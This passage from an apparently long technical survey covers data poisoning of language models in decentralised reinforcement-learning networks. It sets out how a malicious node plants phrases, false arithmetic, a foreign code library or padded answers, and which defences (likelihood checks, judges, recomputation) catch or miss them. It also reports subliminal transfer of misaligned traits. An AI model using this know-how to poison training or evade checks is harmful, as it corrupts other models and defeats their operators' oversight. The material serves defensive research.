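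The unfamiliar text can receive a stronger push than the mathematics. The push on the model's score for a token is proportional to the token's advantage multiplied by 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. A routine token with a probability of 0.95 therefore gets only 5% of the full push, while the first word of a phrase that the model would almost never write gets nearly all of it.

Correcting for which model wrote the text could reduce this effect. Standard reinforcement learning can weight a completion by how likely the learning model was to write it, relative to the model that did. SAPO and the attack experiments do not apply this weighting, because they treat every completion as the learning model's own. Among untrusted nodes, the correction would also depend on the sender reporting its probabilities honestly.

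### Vertical and horizontal sharing

An attacker's options depend on how the network divides the work. Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In vertical sharing, which SAPO uses, each node chooses its own prompts and supplies all the completions for them. In horizontal sharing, all nodes answer the same prompts, and each supplies a few of the completions for every prompt.

Suppose four nodes need 12 completions for each of 32 prompts. Each node writes 96 completions under either arrangement.

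| | Vertical sharing | Horizontal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts each node answers | 8 of its own | all 32 |
| Completions it writes per prompt | 12 | 3 |
| Groups that one malicious node can affect | 8 | 32 |
| Its share of each affected group | 100% | 25% |

If all nodes are honest and hold the same model, the two arrangements are equivalent, because it makes no difference which copy of the model writes which completion. They differ for an attacker, which under vertical sharing can choose prompts that suit the attack and control every completion in the group, including those its poisoned ones compete with. Under horizontal sharing, it can submit poisoned completions for every prompt in the batch, but these have to compete with honest completions.

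In SAPO, the sender also supplies the reference answer to each question. If the other nodes did not check that answer, a vertical attacker could also make them reward false answers. The attacks in *Hail to the Thief* do not rely on this, since they use questions from a public dataset and their final answers are correct.

### Four attacks

The version of Blagoev and colleagues' paper in the *Findings of ACL 2026* covers four attacks. In each, one of four nodes was malicious, and all nodes used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Three of the attacks used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. In the fourth, which targeted code, the models solved mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. As above, each batch had 32 prompts with 12 completions per prompt.

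For the first three attacks, the table gives the attack success rate, the share of honest nodes' outputs that show the behaviour the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Sharing | What the attacker added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Horizontal | "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning | Nearly 100% |
| False arithmetic | Vertical | 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5 within the reasoning | About 90% |
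| Foreign code library | Horizontal | Calls to a library that the attacker could own | Just over 50% |
| Overlong answers | Vertical | Correct but needlessly long reasoning | Length more than doubled |

The false arithmetic attack passed a 50% success rate within 20 rounds of training, and the most successful attack approached 100% in about 50 rounds. The honest nodes then included the attacker's text in the completions they shared.

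The phrase is harmless and stands in for anything an attacker might want a model to write, such as an insult or an advertisement. Blagoev and colleagues also had the attacker begin every sentence with "Gleeb Glorp Glub" to show that the choice of words hardly matters.

The arithmetic attack is harder to notice. The attacker used only questions whose solutions involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. These are rare in GSM8K, so the attacker needed vertical sharing to choose them. It inserted the false step into the working, then continued with the true value. In one example, two cartons of milk at $2 each cost $5, but the next line adds $4 to the bill and the final answer is right.

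The honest models did not always copy this last part of the trick. One wrote that 2 + 2 rides made 5, then multiplied by 5 and got the wrong answer. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that involve 2 and 2 but changed little on others, so an operator who looked only at the overall score might miss the attack.

The success rate for this attack counts only calculations that gave exactly 5 as successes, and excludes completions that did not add or multiply 2 and 2. Some honest models output 2 + 2 = 3, which counted as a failure for the attacker even though the model had clearly been damaged.

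The figure for the code attack may also be too low as a measure of danger. The malicious library offered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and an attack counted as a success only if the model's program ran one of these functions. Models often imported the library without using it, or called functions it lacked, such as exponentiation. But Python runs the main body of a library as soon as a program imports it, so an attacker who owned the library would not need the program to call anything. However, the attack made the honest models noticeably worse at the task, which would give their owners some warning.

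Overlong answers make a model slower and more expensive to run and slow down training for every node, though they do not make the model wrong. The experiments limited each prompt and its completion to 1,024 tokens in total. Raising the limit to 1,280 or 1,536 did not make the answers much longer.

### How much weight the poison gets

The advantage formula shows how strongly a group of completions pushes a model towards the attacker's text. Suppose a share p of the group is poisoned and earns a reward of 1, and all the honest completions are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is then p. The variance is

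p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each poisoned completion therefore has an advantage of

(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

Multiplying this by the share p gives the total weight of the poison in the group:

p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p))

Bay and Yearick prove a more general form of this result. When k of G completions are correct, the GRPO update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction of the correct completions and that of the incorrect ones. Here all the correct completions are poisoned, so k/G is p.

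| Poisoned share of the group | Advantage of each poisoned completion | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 5 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The weight peaks when half the group is poisoned, but poisoning a quarter of the group already gives 87% of the maximum. Even one poisoned completion in 12 gives more than half the maximum, because GRPO greatly magnifies a rare success. This is useful in honest training, where a model needs to learn as much as possible from the one time it solved a hard problem. But it also gives a small minority a large influence on questions that the honest models cannot yet answer. If every honest completion is wrong, the model would learn nothing from the group without the attacker, so the poisoned completions determine the whole update.

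As the last row of the table shows, an attacker who controls a whole group should not poison all of it, because the advantages would all be zero if every completion earned a reward of 1. In the arithmetic attack, the malicious node therefore made half its completions correct and poisoned, and filled the other half with random text that earned no reward.

### Why honest training does not remove the phrase

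One might expect honest nodes to unlearn the phrase, because they also train on their own completions. The algebra shows why they do not. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if the poisoned completions have a total weight of W, the honest ones have a total of −W. Suppose a share s of the honest completions now contain the phrase, and that the phrase makes no difference to whether an answer is right. On average, those completions carry a weight of −sW. The net push towards the phrase is then

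W − sW = W(1 − s)

which stays positive until s reaches 1. The push weakens only because the honest models already write the phrase nearly every time, which fits the success rate of almost 100%.

False arithmetic is different, because a model that has learned that 2 + 2 = 5 will sometimes get the wrong final answer and lose its reward. A program that calls a function missing from the attacker's library will also fail. In both cases the reward works against the attack, which may partly explain why these two attacks had lower success rates.

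### What happens as honest models improve

The poison loses weight as honest completions improve. If a share h of the honest completions are right, the group's mean reward is m = p + (1 − p)h, and the total weight of the poison becomes

p × √((1 − m)/m)

The table applies this to horizontal sharing with a quarter of each group poisoned.

| Honest completions that are right | Advantage of each poisoned completion | Total weight of the poison |
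|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When honest completions are right 40% of the time, the poison has about half its original weight, and the attacker would do best to control about 60% of the group instead of half. Blagoev and colleagues found a slower decline because they modelled honest rewards as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of as right or wrong. Their assumptions give a weight of about 0.33 when the average honest reward is 0.4. The right-or-wrong version is closer to their experiments, in which completions earned either 0 or 1.

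An attacker would therefore do best to attack early, while the honest models are still weak. This also suggests that starting with models that can already do most of the task could reduce the danger, although they would have less to learn from each other.

Improving the honest models offers less protection under vertical sharing, because an attacker who fills half of each of its groups with wrong answers keeps a weight of 0.50 in those groups, however good the other nodes become. SAPO discards uninformative groups, which could even help the attacker, because a group that is half right and half wrong always passes the filter. If the attacker supplies 25% of all groups and the filter removes 44% of the honest ones, as it would on Big-Math by Bay and Yearick's estimate, the attacker's share of the remaining groups rises to 37%.

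Blagoev and colleagues repeated their attacks on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. The attacks still passed a 50% success rate within 20 rounds, but most took longer to work than on the smaller models, as the calculation predicts for models that answer more questions correctly. The code attack was less effective, possibly because the larger models corrected the behaviour quickly. The overlong answers were a bigger problem than with the smaller models, probably because larger models are better at writing long chains of reasoning.

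Even the larger of these models is small by current standards, and every test had only three honest nodes. In a network of thousands, one malicious node would supply a tiny share of the text, unless its owner registered many others. The experiments show how quickly one malicious node can change three honest ones, but not how much a lone attacker could change a network the size of Gensyn's demonstration.

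### Whether hiding the answers would help

The attacker has to give correct answers, so a network might try to keep the answers secret. This is difficult because nodes need the answers, or a program that can check them, to compute the rewards. SAPO sends the answers out with the questions. A network that uses horizontal sharing could instead reveal the answers only after every node has submitted its completions.

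But Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker may find the answers on the internet, or use a model that can already do the task. The attacker also doesn't need to be right every time. Suppose four of 16 completions are poisoned, only two of the four are right, and all the honest ones are wrong. The two right completions have an advantage of 2.65 each and the two wrong ones −0.38, which gives the poison a total weight of 0.28, about two-thirds of the 0.43 it would have if all four were right.

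Robust averaging cannot directly replace secrecy here. *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's blog post about the research, explains that those methods look for statistical outliers among gradients or weights, and that the nodes in these networks send neither. A node that wants to keep out the attacker's text therefore has to examine each completion before training on it.

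## 2025–2026: filtering the completions that nodes receive

The closest equivalent to robust averaging for text would be to discard completions whose rewards are outliers. Blagoev and colleagues rejected this approach because GRPO learns most from those completions.

A filter that discarded every completion whose reward was more than two standard deviations from its group's mean could remove honest successes and keep poisoned completions. If an honest model solves a hard problem once in 12 attempts, the reward for the correct completion is 3.32 standard deviations above the mean, so the filter would discard it. The remaining rewards in the group would all be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. If a malicious node supplies three poisoned but correct completions and the other nine are wrong, the reward for each poisoned completion is only 1.73 standard deviations above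 the mean, so the filter would keep all three. The filter would do the most harm early in training, when honest successes are rare.

Another simple idea is to hold the model close to its starting point. The original form of GRPO includes a penalty for this:

β × D(current model ‖ original model)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from their original values, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Many later versions of GRPO omit the penalty because it rarely improves training and requires a second model in memory. Blagoev and colleagues restored it and repeated the attack that inserts "All hail to the thief", with β at 0.01 and at 0.1. The penalty gave minimal protection and made honest training worse. It applies equally to changes that improve the model's mathematics and changes that make it produce the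 phrase. The phrase is also short, so it probably adds little to the average divergence over a long answer.

### Checking whether the model could have written the text

In a same-model network, a node can test a received completion against its own copy of the model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it picks one at random. Programs often restrict the choice to the k most likely tokens, a method called top-k sampling. If the agreed k is 50, even one token from outside the 50 most likely at that point shows that the sender did not follow the agreed procedure.

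The check has three steps:

1. The node runs the prompt and the completion through its model.
2. At each position, it ranks the token that the sender chose against all the alternatives.
3. It rejects the completion if any token falls outside the top 50.

This takes much less time than generating the completion, because a model generates one token at a time but can compute the probabilities for every position in a finished text in a single pass.

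The check stopped the inserted phrase completely. A model that has just begun reasoning about laptop prices would hardly ever continue with "hail", so at least one word of the phrase falls outside the top 50. The check also stopped calls to the attacker's code library, whose name is similarly improbable.

The check did not stop the false arithmetic. In the first version of the paper, it caught an average of only 21.5% of those completions over 20 rounds of training. Numbers are likely to follow "2 + 2 =", so 5 is often among the 50 most likely tokens even though the model would rarely choose it. The check tests only whether each token is in the top 50, so it can accept one with a probability of one in ten thousand. Overlong answers pass for the same reason, since they consist of ordinary words.

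A smaller k would make the check stricter, but it would also reject honest nodes' work unless they sampled from the smaller set. Narrower sampling makes a group's completions more alike, and GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures in each group. A node could instead repeat the sender's random choices exactly, if all nodes used reproducible arithmetic and published their random seeds.

The check also has to be in place from the start, because once the honest models have learned to write the phrase, its words are among the most likely tokens and the check accepts them. Similarly, false arithmetic that gets through early makes later examples harder to catch.

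Networks whose nodes run different models cannot use this method, because each node would need a copy of every other participant's model, which is impractical when there are many. Testing the text against the node's own model would not help either, because a token that one model would never choose may be a normal choice for another. A small model trains alongside a larger one to learn solutions it would be unlikely to find alone, and this check would reject many of them.

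### Asking another model to judge

For mixed-model networks, Blagoev and colleagues used a judge, a separate language model that reads each received completion and answers yes or no. The judge's instructions are to examine every sentence and every mathematical step, write down any criticisms, and then decide. Any significant criticism means no. The decision multiplies the ordinary reward:

reward = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) × (1 if the judge accepts, otherwise 0)

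A poisoned completion with the right answer therefore gets a reward of zero if the judge rejects it. It stays in the group, so GRPO makes its text less likely if another completion in the group gets a positive reward.

A graded mark from the judge would be a much weaker defence than a yes or no. GRPO divides each completion's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. If every poisoned completion earned 0.3 and every honest one was wrong and earned 0, both quantities would shrink in proportion to the mark, and the poisoned completions would have the same advantage as if they had earned 1. Early in training, when the honest models write mostly gibberish, even a judge that gave poisoned completions low marks would probably mark them above most of the alternatives.

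The first version of the paper used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the judge, which blocked 91.7% of the completions with the inserted phrase and 95.2% of those with false arithmetic. The later version used a judge with 14 billion parameters and also measured how often this judge accepted honest reference solutions. The table gives the percentage of completions the larger judge accepted, with and without written reasoning before the decision.

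| Completion | Accepted with reasoning (%) | Accepted without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False arithmetic | 1.54 | 19.44 |
| Inserted phrase | 3.75 | 86 |
| Honest reference solution | 74.75 | 95 |

Without reasoning, the judge accepted completions containing the phrase almost as often as honest work. A false sum is plainly an error, but the phrase does not affect the solution, so a judge that decides quickly tends to overlook it. Checking the text sentence by sentence exposes the phrase, but it also led the judge to reject a quarter of the honest solutions.

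To see what these rates mean for training, suppose a malicious node supplies three poisoned completions in each group of 12 and the honest models answer correctly 20% of the time. Each group then contains an average of 1.8 correct honest completions. If the judge treats these correct completions as it treated the reference solutions, the shares are as follows.

| Filter | Poisoned completions rewarded per group | Honest completions rewarded per group | Poisoned share of rewarded completions (%) |
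|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.8 | 63 |
| Judge without reasoning | 2.58 | 1.71 | 60 |
| Judge with reasoning | 0.11 | 1.35 | 8 |

The judge is therefore of little use against the phrase unless it reasons first. Even then, the poisoned completions that pass can have a disproportionate influence. If every honest completion is wrong and only one of the three poisoned ones passes, its advantage is 3.32, compared with 1.73 each if all three pass. At an acceptance rate of 3.75%, exactly one passes in about a tenth of such groups.

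Blagoev and colleagues had the judge sample from its ten most likely tokens. Always taking the most likely token worked very poorly, and sampling from a larger set let too many attacks through by chance.

### The false arithmetic that spread anyway

With the judge in place, the honest models still learned false arithmetic at first, and the behaviour spread until about round 50, after which they unlearned it. A network that stopped training before then would have kept the fault. Blagoev and colleagues therefore overstate the protection against false arithmetic when they write in the published paper's abstract that the two defences "prevent all but" the attack with overlong answers.

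An acceptance rate of 1.54% makes this possible. The malicious node sends 48 poisoned completions per round in this attack, so about 37 would pass in 50 rounds, often as the only rewarded completion in their group. The later recovery probably came from the honest nodes' own groups. As the models improved, completions with a false sum were increasingly compared with correct ones, and they lost their reward whenever the error made the final answer wrong or the judge detected it.

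### What the judge costs

The judge slows learning because it withholds the reward from some honest successes. It also adds a lot of computation. In these tests, each node writes 96 completions per round and receives 288. Judging the 288 would take about 28 times as much computation as a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs to write its 96, assuming that each critique is as long as the completion it judges and that computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters. Nodes could divide the judging, but they would then have to trust each other's verdicts.

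A judge must also already be good at the task. School mathematics suits this defence because a 14-billion-parameter model can solve most of the problems. But the network could then have trained its small models directly on the larger model's solutions, without accepting completions from untrusted nodes. The approach is more useful where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, but Blagoev and colleagues did not test it on such a task. When they released the first version, they had not managed to use the judge on code, which they found harder to assess.

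The attackers in these experiments did not adapt to either filter but reused completions that had worked against undefended nodes. The rejection rates therefore apply to attackers who do not know about the filter or do not respond to it. An attacker may also write text designed to make a judge approve it, a case that Blagoev and colleagues left to future work. Neither filter has yet been tested against an attack built to defeat it, like the one El Mhamdi and colleagues used to expose Krum's weakness.

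### Letting the models judge for themselves

A node could avoid running a separate judge by using the model it is training as the judge. Blagoev and colleagues tried this and found that it performed poorly. The training included no signal about which completions were malicious. Rejecting a completion could only lower the total reward, so a model did best by accepting every one.

A judge that accepts every completion provides no defence, because it multiplies every reward by 1 and leaves the advantages unchanged. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that write plans for another program to carry out, proves more generally that a judge adds nothing to the ranking if it gives every completion in a group the same score, whatever that score is. The paper adds that nearly constant scores are almost as useless.

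Blagoev and colleagues also had the models criticise and rewrite the completions they received before training on them. The results were unstable. Some models learned to remove the unwanted text, while others copied it and so learned it.

They suggest that an ideal defence would reward each token separately, so that a model could learn the correct mathematics in a poisoned completion without learning the phrase next to it. They consider this impractical because a judge that could assess the task token by token would already have to be very good at the task.

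### Limits on length

Overlong answers got past both filters because every token was plausible and every step was correct. The judge's instructions called for succinct solutions, but the judge did not reliably reject long ones.

A token limit stops the attack from making answers ever longer, but the pressure towards longer answers remains below the limit. The limit also cuts off honest solutions to hard problems, which may need more tokens than average. Any network that trains models to reason at length has to set the limit high, which gives the attacker more room to lengthen answers.

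A network could also reduce the reward for long answers, but GRPO makes the penalty uneven. Suppose a short correct answer earns 1 and a long correct one earns 0.8. The table shows the advantage of each type of answer in a group of 12 that includes three long, correct answers from a malicious node.

| Honest short answers that are right | Long answers: advantage without the penalty | Long answers: advantage with the penalty | Correct short answers: advantage with the penalty |
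|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 1.73 | 1.73 | – |
| 3 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.58 |

The penalty makes no difference when no honest answer is right, for the same reason that a graded mark from the judge would make none. It works well only once the honest models can solve the problem. Until then, the long answer is the only correct example in the group, and the models learn its length along with its content.

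### What a judge teaches

A judge that helps set the reward shapes what honest models learn, even when there is no attacker. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines this with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that answered trivia questions. An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so a model gained by answering only when the judge was more likely than not to accept. After 120 steps of GRPO, the models had taken on the judge's blind spots but not its knowledge. Training penalised drift from the original model throughout, at twice the largest weight that Blagoev and colleagues had tried. If every node in a network uses the same judge, all the models could acquire the same errors.

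A judge may pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge that scored each list was a copy of the same model, which they had made to prefer one animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. The model being trained received only the scores, never any text from the judge. In 17 of the 46 settings that gave usable results, its preference still moved towards the judge's animal, compared with a model whose judge preferred a different animal. When they removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared.

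The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% and often made no measurable difference to the model's answers. The judge also scored text by its log-probability, which carries much more information than a yes or no. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But undesirable dispositions, such as a liking for rude or harsh answers, did reach the trained models' answers in some settings. A network that distributes one judge to all its nodes should therefore choose it carefully, because whoever supplies the judge has an influence that no filter on the nodes' completions would reveal.

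### Traits that leave no trace in the text

Both filters rely on harmful text containing something unusual, such as an improbable token or a false step. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that text can be harmful without it. They trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it behave badly in many unrelated ways, and had it solve school mathematics problems. They then removed every solution with a wrong answer or any sign of bad behaviour, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. When asked neutral questions, the new model gave misaligned answers, some of which recommended murder, about 8% of the time. The rate was less than 1% for models trained on solutions from well-behaved copies.

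The effect, called subliminal learning, appears only when the two models share the same or closely matched starting parameters. Nodes in a same-model network meet this condition by design. An attacker could train its copy of the shared model to behave badly, then have it write ordinary correct solutions that contain nothing for a judge to reject. Most of the copy's tokens would probably also be in the top 50, since it would still resemble the original, although a single improbable token would be enough for the likelihood check to reject a completion. Blagoev and colleagues list this attack as future work and expect it to be "virtually impossible to defend against".

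Everyday prose can carry such traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal, and filtered them strictly for fidelity to the original text. Training on these paraphrases raised another model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the original text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Even a judge that understood every sentence would have had no reason to reject the paraphrases.

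It is less clear how much of this danger would carry over to a GRPO network. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the new model learned only by imitating one source, whereas a malicious node in the *Hail to the Thief* tests supplied a quarter of the text, and only its above-average completions pushed the honest models towards its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the training of a small set of added parameters. If that is right, nodes that update all their parameters are at much less risk. The paper tests models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1, so it cannot directly settle what happened in the mathematics experiment. Cloud and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on any output of a model with the same starting point moves the learner towards that model or, in rare cases,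 leaves it no closer. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, but it does not give the size of the movement.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing the model that wrote the text instead of the text itself, and recording where training data came from. A company can do both with its own models. In an open network, the sender runs the model on its own machine, so the other nodes would first need proof of which model wrote each completion.

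## 2018–2026: checking by recomputation that work was done as agreed

Validators can establish which model produced a completion, or whether a gradient is genuine, by repeating the calculation. If every node must run an agreed program on agreed inputs, only one result is correct, so a validator can check a contribution without judging its content. Gorbunov and colleagues audited gradients this way in 2021. The methods differ in how much work they repeat and how they handle slight differences between honest computers' results.

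### Giving the same work to several nodes

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assigns each gradient to several nodes. In the simplest version, the server divides the nodes into groups of 2f + 1, where f is the number of Byzantine nodes in the whole network, and every node in a group uses the same data. Even if all the Byzantine nodes are in one group, at least f + 1 of its members send the correct vector. The server accepts each group's majority vector and adds up the results.

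The sum is exactly what a network without attackers would have computed. Attacks that hide within the variation between honest nodes' results, such as the one in *A Little Is Enough*, fail because honest nodes repeating the same calculation get identical results. The proof also holds when attackers cooperate and know the data and the defence. But like Gorbunov and colleagues' audits, the method does not work with private data.

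The paper proves that any method needs at least 2f + 1 copies of each piece to recover the exact sum when f nodes are malicious. To tolerate 20 malicious nodes among 100, the network must compute everything 41 times, so the 100 nodes do only as much useful work as about 2.4 nodes would without the repetition.

The table gives the seconds per round in a test with 45 nodes, five of them malicious, training a large image classifier.

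| | Plain average | Geometric median | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing gradients | 1.6 | 1.7 | 20.8 |
| Communication | 28.0 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Encoding and combining | 0.1 | 212.3 | 8.0 |
| Total | 29.7 | 253.8 | 68.2 |

DRACO's nodes spent 13 times as long computing gradients as under plain averaging, but each round took only 2.3 times as long because communication was slow under both methods. DRACO's speed advantage over the geometric median depends on how slowly the tested implementation computed the median.

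### Why honest computers disagree

A vote like this works only if honest nodes get identical results. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the number of texts in a batch.

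In a language model, a tiny difference can change one token and therefore everything after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests of reasoning models that always chose the most likely token. Their answers to nearly every problem still diverged within about 100 tokens across different hardware setups.

One solution is to fix the order in which numbers are added. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library developed at Gensyn that does this. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute the entries in parallel while adding the terms of each one in a set order. With RepOps, training a model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The 2025 version supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per node.

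In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that this slowdown is often unnecessary. Standard software gave identical results on the same type of GPU whenever the software version, hardware setup and batch size matched. If a node records these details, a validator can reproduce every bit of its results. The exceptions were a few programs whose parallel units add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also reproduced the calculations of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so a validator does not need to own the same chip.

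Other tests show that recomputation still produces some mismatches. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on the same input produced different tokens.

### Settling a dispute with one operation

Verde uses reproducible operations to replace the majority vote. A client gives the same job to two or more nodes and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds the point where their calculations diverged:

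1. Each node sends hashes of its model's state at, for example, 20 points during training.
2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The nodes repeat that interval and send hashes from 20 points within it, and so on until the interval is a single training step.
3. The nodes send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
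4. The referee performs that operation itself and rejects the node that got it wrong. If the nodes disagree about which operation or inputs to use, it can usually settle the matter from the agreed program and the earlier hashes.

For a job of 8,000 steps, the intervals shrink from 400 steps to 20 and then to 1, so the nodes repeat 421 steps, about 5% of the job. The referee's single operation needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. In Gorbunov and colleagues' method, by contrast, every node in the network had to recompute a disputed gradient.

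Verde's referee accepts the right result if at least one of the chosen nodes is honest. Suppose a client picks three nodes at random from a large network and all malicious nodes return the same false result. A majority vote fails if at least two of the three are malicious, while Verde fails only if all three are.

| Malicious share of the network | Majority vote accepts the false result (%) | Verde accepts the false result (%) |
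|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 35.2 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 64.8 | 21.6 |

Verde needs f + 1 copies of the work, instead of 2f + 1, to guarantee a correct result with f malicious nodes. It works even when most nodes are malicious, because the referee can calculate part of the answer itself rather than rely on what the nodes send.

Verde still requires at least two nodes to do every job, and reproducible operations slow both of them down. Arun and colleagues put the total computation at less than ten times what it takes to run the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs of the same work. If all the chosen nodes collude on one false result, there is no dispute, so the referee never checks it. An owner with many Sybil identities can make this more likely. The network therefore needs many independent nodes and must pay honest ones for repeating work and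 for taking part in disputes.

### INTELLECT-2

As with the likelihood check, a validator can examine a finished completion much faster than a node can write it. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect relied on this in May 2025 to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with volunteers' help. In each round, open nodes wrote 16 completions for each of 256 mathematics and coding problems. Trusted machines then trained the model on these completions with GRPO and sent the new weights back. The open nodes did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted machines but never supplied a gradient, so the run needed no robust averaging.

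The main check is TOPLOC. As a node generates text, it records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, with their positions, once every 32 tokens. It encodes them in a short code, called a commitment, and sends this with the text. A trusted validator runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for small rounding differences so that the two machines do not need identical hardware.

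Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, report that a commitment takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. In their tests, the method detected every substituted model, altered prompt and change of numerical precision, with no false alarms. They acknowledge that it has difficulty detecting 8-bit versions of a model and copies with only a little extra training.

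In INTELLECT-2, making the commitments slowed the writing nodes by about 1%, and checking was up to 100 times faster than writing. Prime Intellect reports a smaller advantage in a later run, SYNTHETIC-2, where checking typically took one twenty-fifth of the computation needed to repeat the work. That run produced 4 million completions and wrongly penalised 37, a false alarm rate of 0.000925%. The number of false completions that passed is unknown.

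Validators in INTELLECT-2 also checked how each node had chosen its prompts and tokens:

- **Endings.** Long answers take more computation, so a lazy node might stop early. A completion had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
- **Token probabilities.** A node could let a small model write the text and run the large one only to make the commitments. The large model would then give many of the chosen tokens probabilities near 0, whereas most tokens in its own text have probabilities near 1. Validators looked for this second cluster.
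- **Prompts.** A formula turned the node's address, the training step and the number of files it had already submitted in that step into a seed, which determined its prompts. Nodes therefore could not pick easy problems, or the 2 + 2 problems that Blagoev and colleagues' arithmetic attack needs. But nothing in the formula is secret, so an owner who can register many addresses could search for one that will receive suitable prompts.
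- **Rewards.** The rewards that nodes reported had to lie within a permitted range. This check alone would not detect a node that reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

A node that submitted a bad file lost its place in the network and paid a penalty. To save work, validators checked only a random sample of submissions. If validators check one batch in ten, a false batch goes undetected nine times in ten, so the penalty must be more than nine times the gain from each false batch. Such a penalty can deter free-riders, but a saboteur may accept the loss, because the unchecked text is still used in training.

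### Whether the model chose the text

TOPLOC shows that a text and its activations belong together, but not that the model chose the words. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out that a node could write any text, feed it through the agreed model and send the genuine activations. A completion containing "All hail to the thief" would pass. The test for a second cluster of probabilities might miss it too, because five improbable words hardly change the distribution in an answer of several thousand tokens. Blagoev and colleagues' likelihood check is stricter in this respect, since it rejects a completion for a single improbable token.

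Karvonen and colleagues remove most of a node's freedom to choose tokens by using a shared seed to fix the random numbers used in sampling. A common sampling method adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total. If "The" has a score of 12.0 and "We" has 11.5, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.2 and 1.4, "We" wins with a total of 12.9. If the node instead sends "All", with a score of 1.0 and a random number of 0.5, its total is 11.4 below the winner's. Over 98% of the tokens that honest nodes sent matched the validator's prediction, and most of the others differed because rounding changed the winner when totals were nearly tied.

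Recomputing the output with a fixed seed could catch the false arithmetic that the likelihood check missed. With that seed, the model would almost always have chosen 4 after "2 + 2 =", so a 5 would be suspicious. The method could also expose a node that uses a misbehaving copy of the shared model to write harmless-looking solutions, a subliminal attack that can't be detected by judging their content.

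However, the experiments tested for faulty settings, not planted text. The standard method caps each token's gap and averages the gaps over many tokens, so it could miss a short planted phrase. To guard against poisoning, a network would also have to check the largest gaps. Small changes to a model are harder to detect because over 95% of its tokens often still match. Some of these changes took thousands of tokens to identify.

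The network must also assign the seed. If a node can choose its own, it can generate many genuine completions and submit only those that suit it. Finding a behaviour that the shared model shows once in 1,000 completions would take about 1,000 attempts, and every token in the chosen completion would be genuine. INTELLECT-2's seed fixed the prompts, but the checks described for that run did not fix the random choices within a completion. SYNTHETIC-2 added a sampling check based on reproducible random numbers.

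### Cheaper checks and stronger proofs

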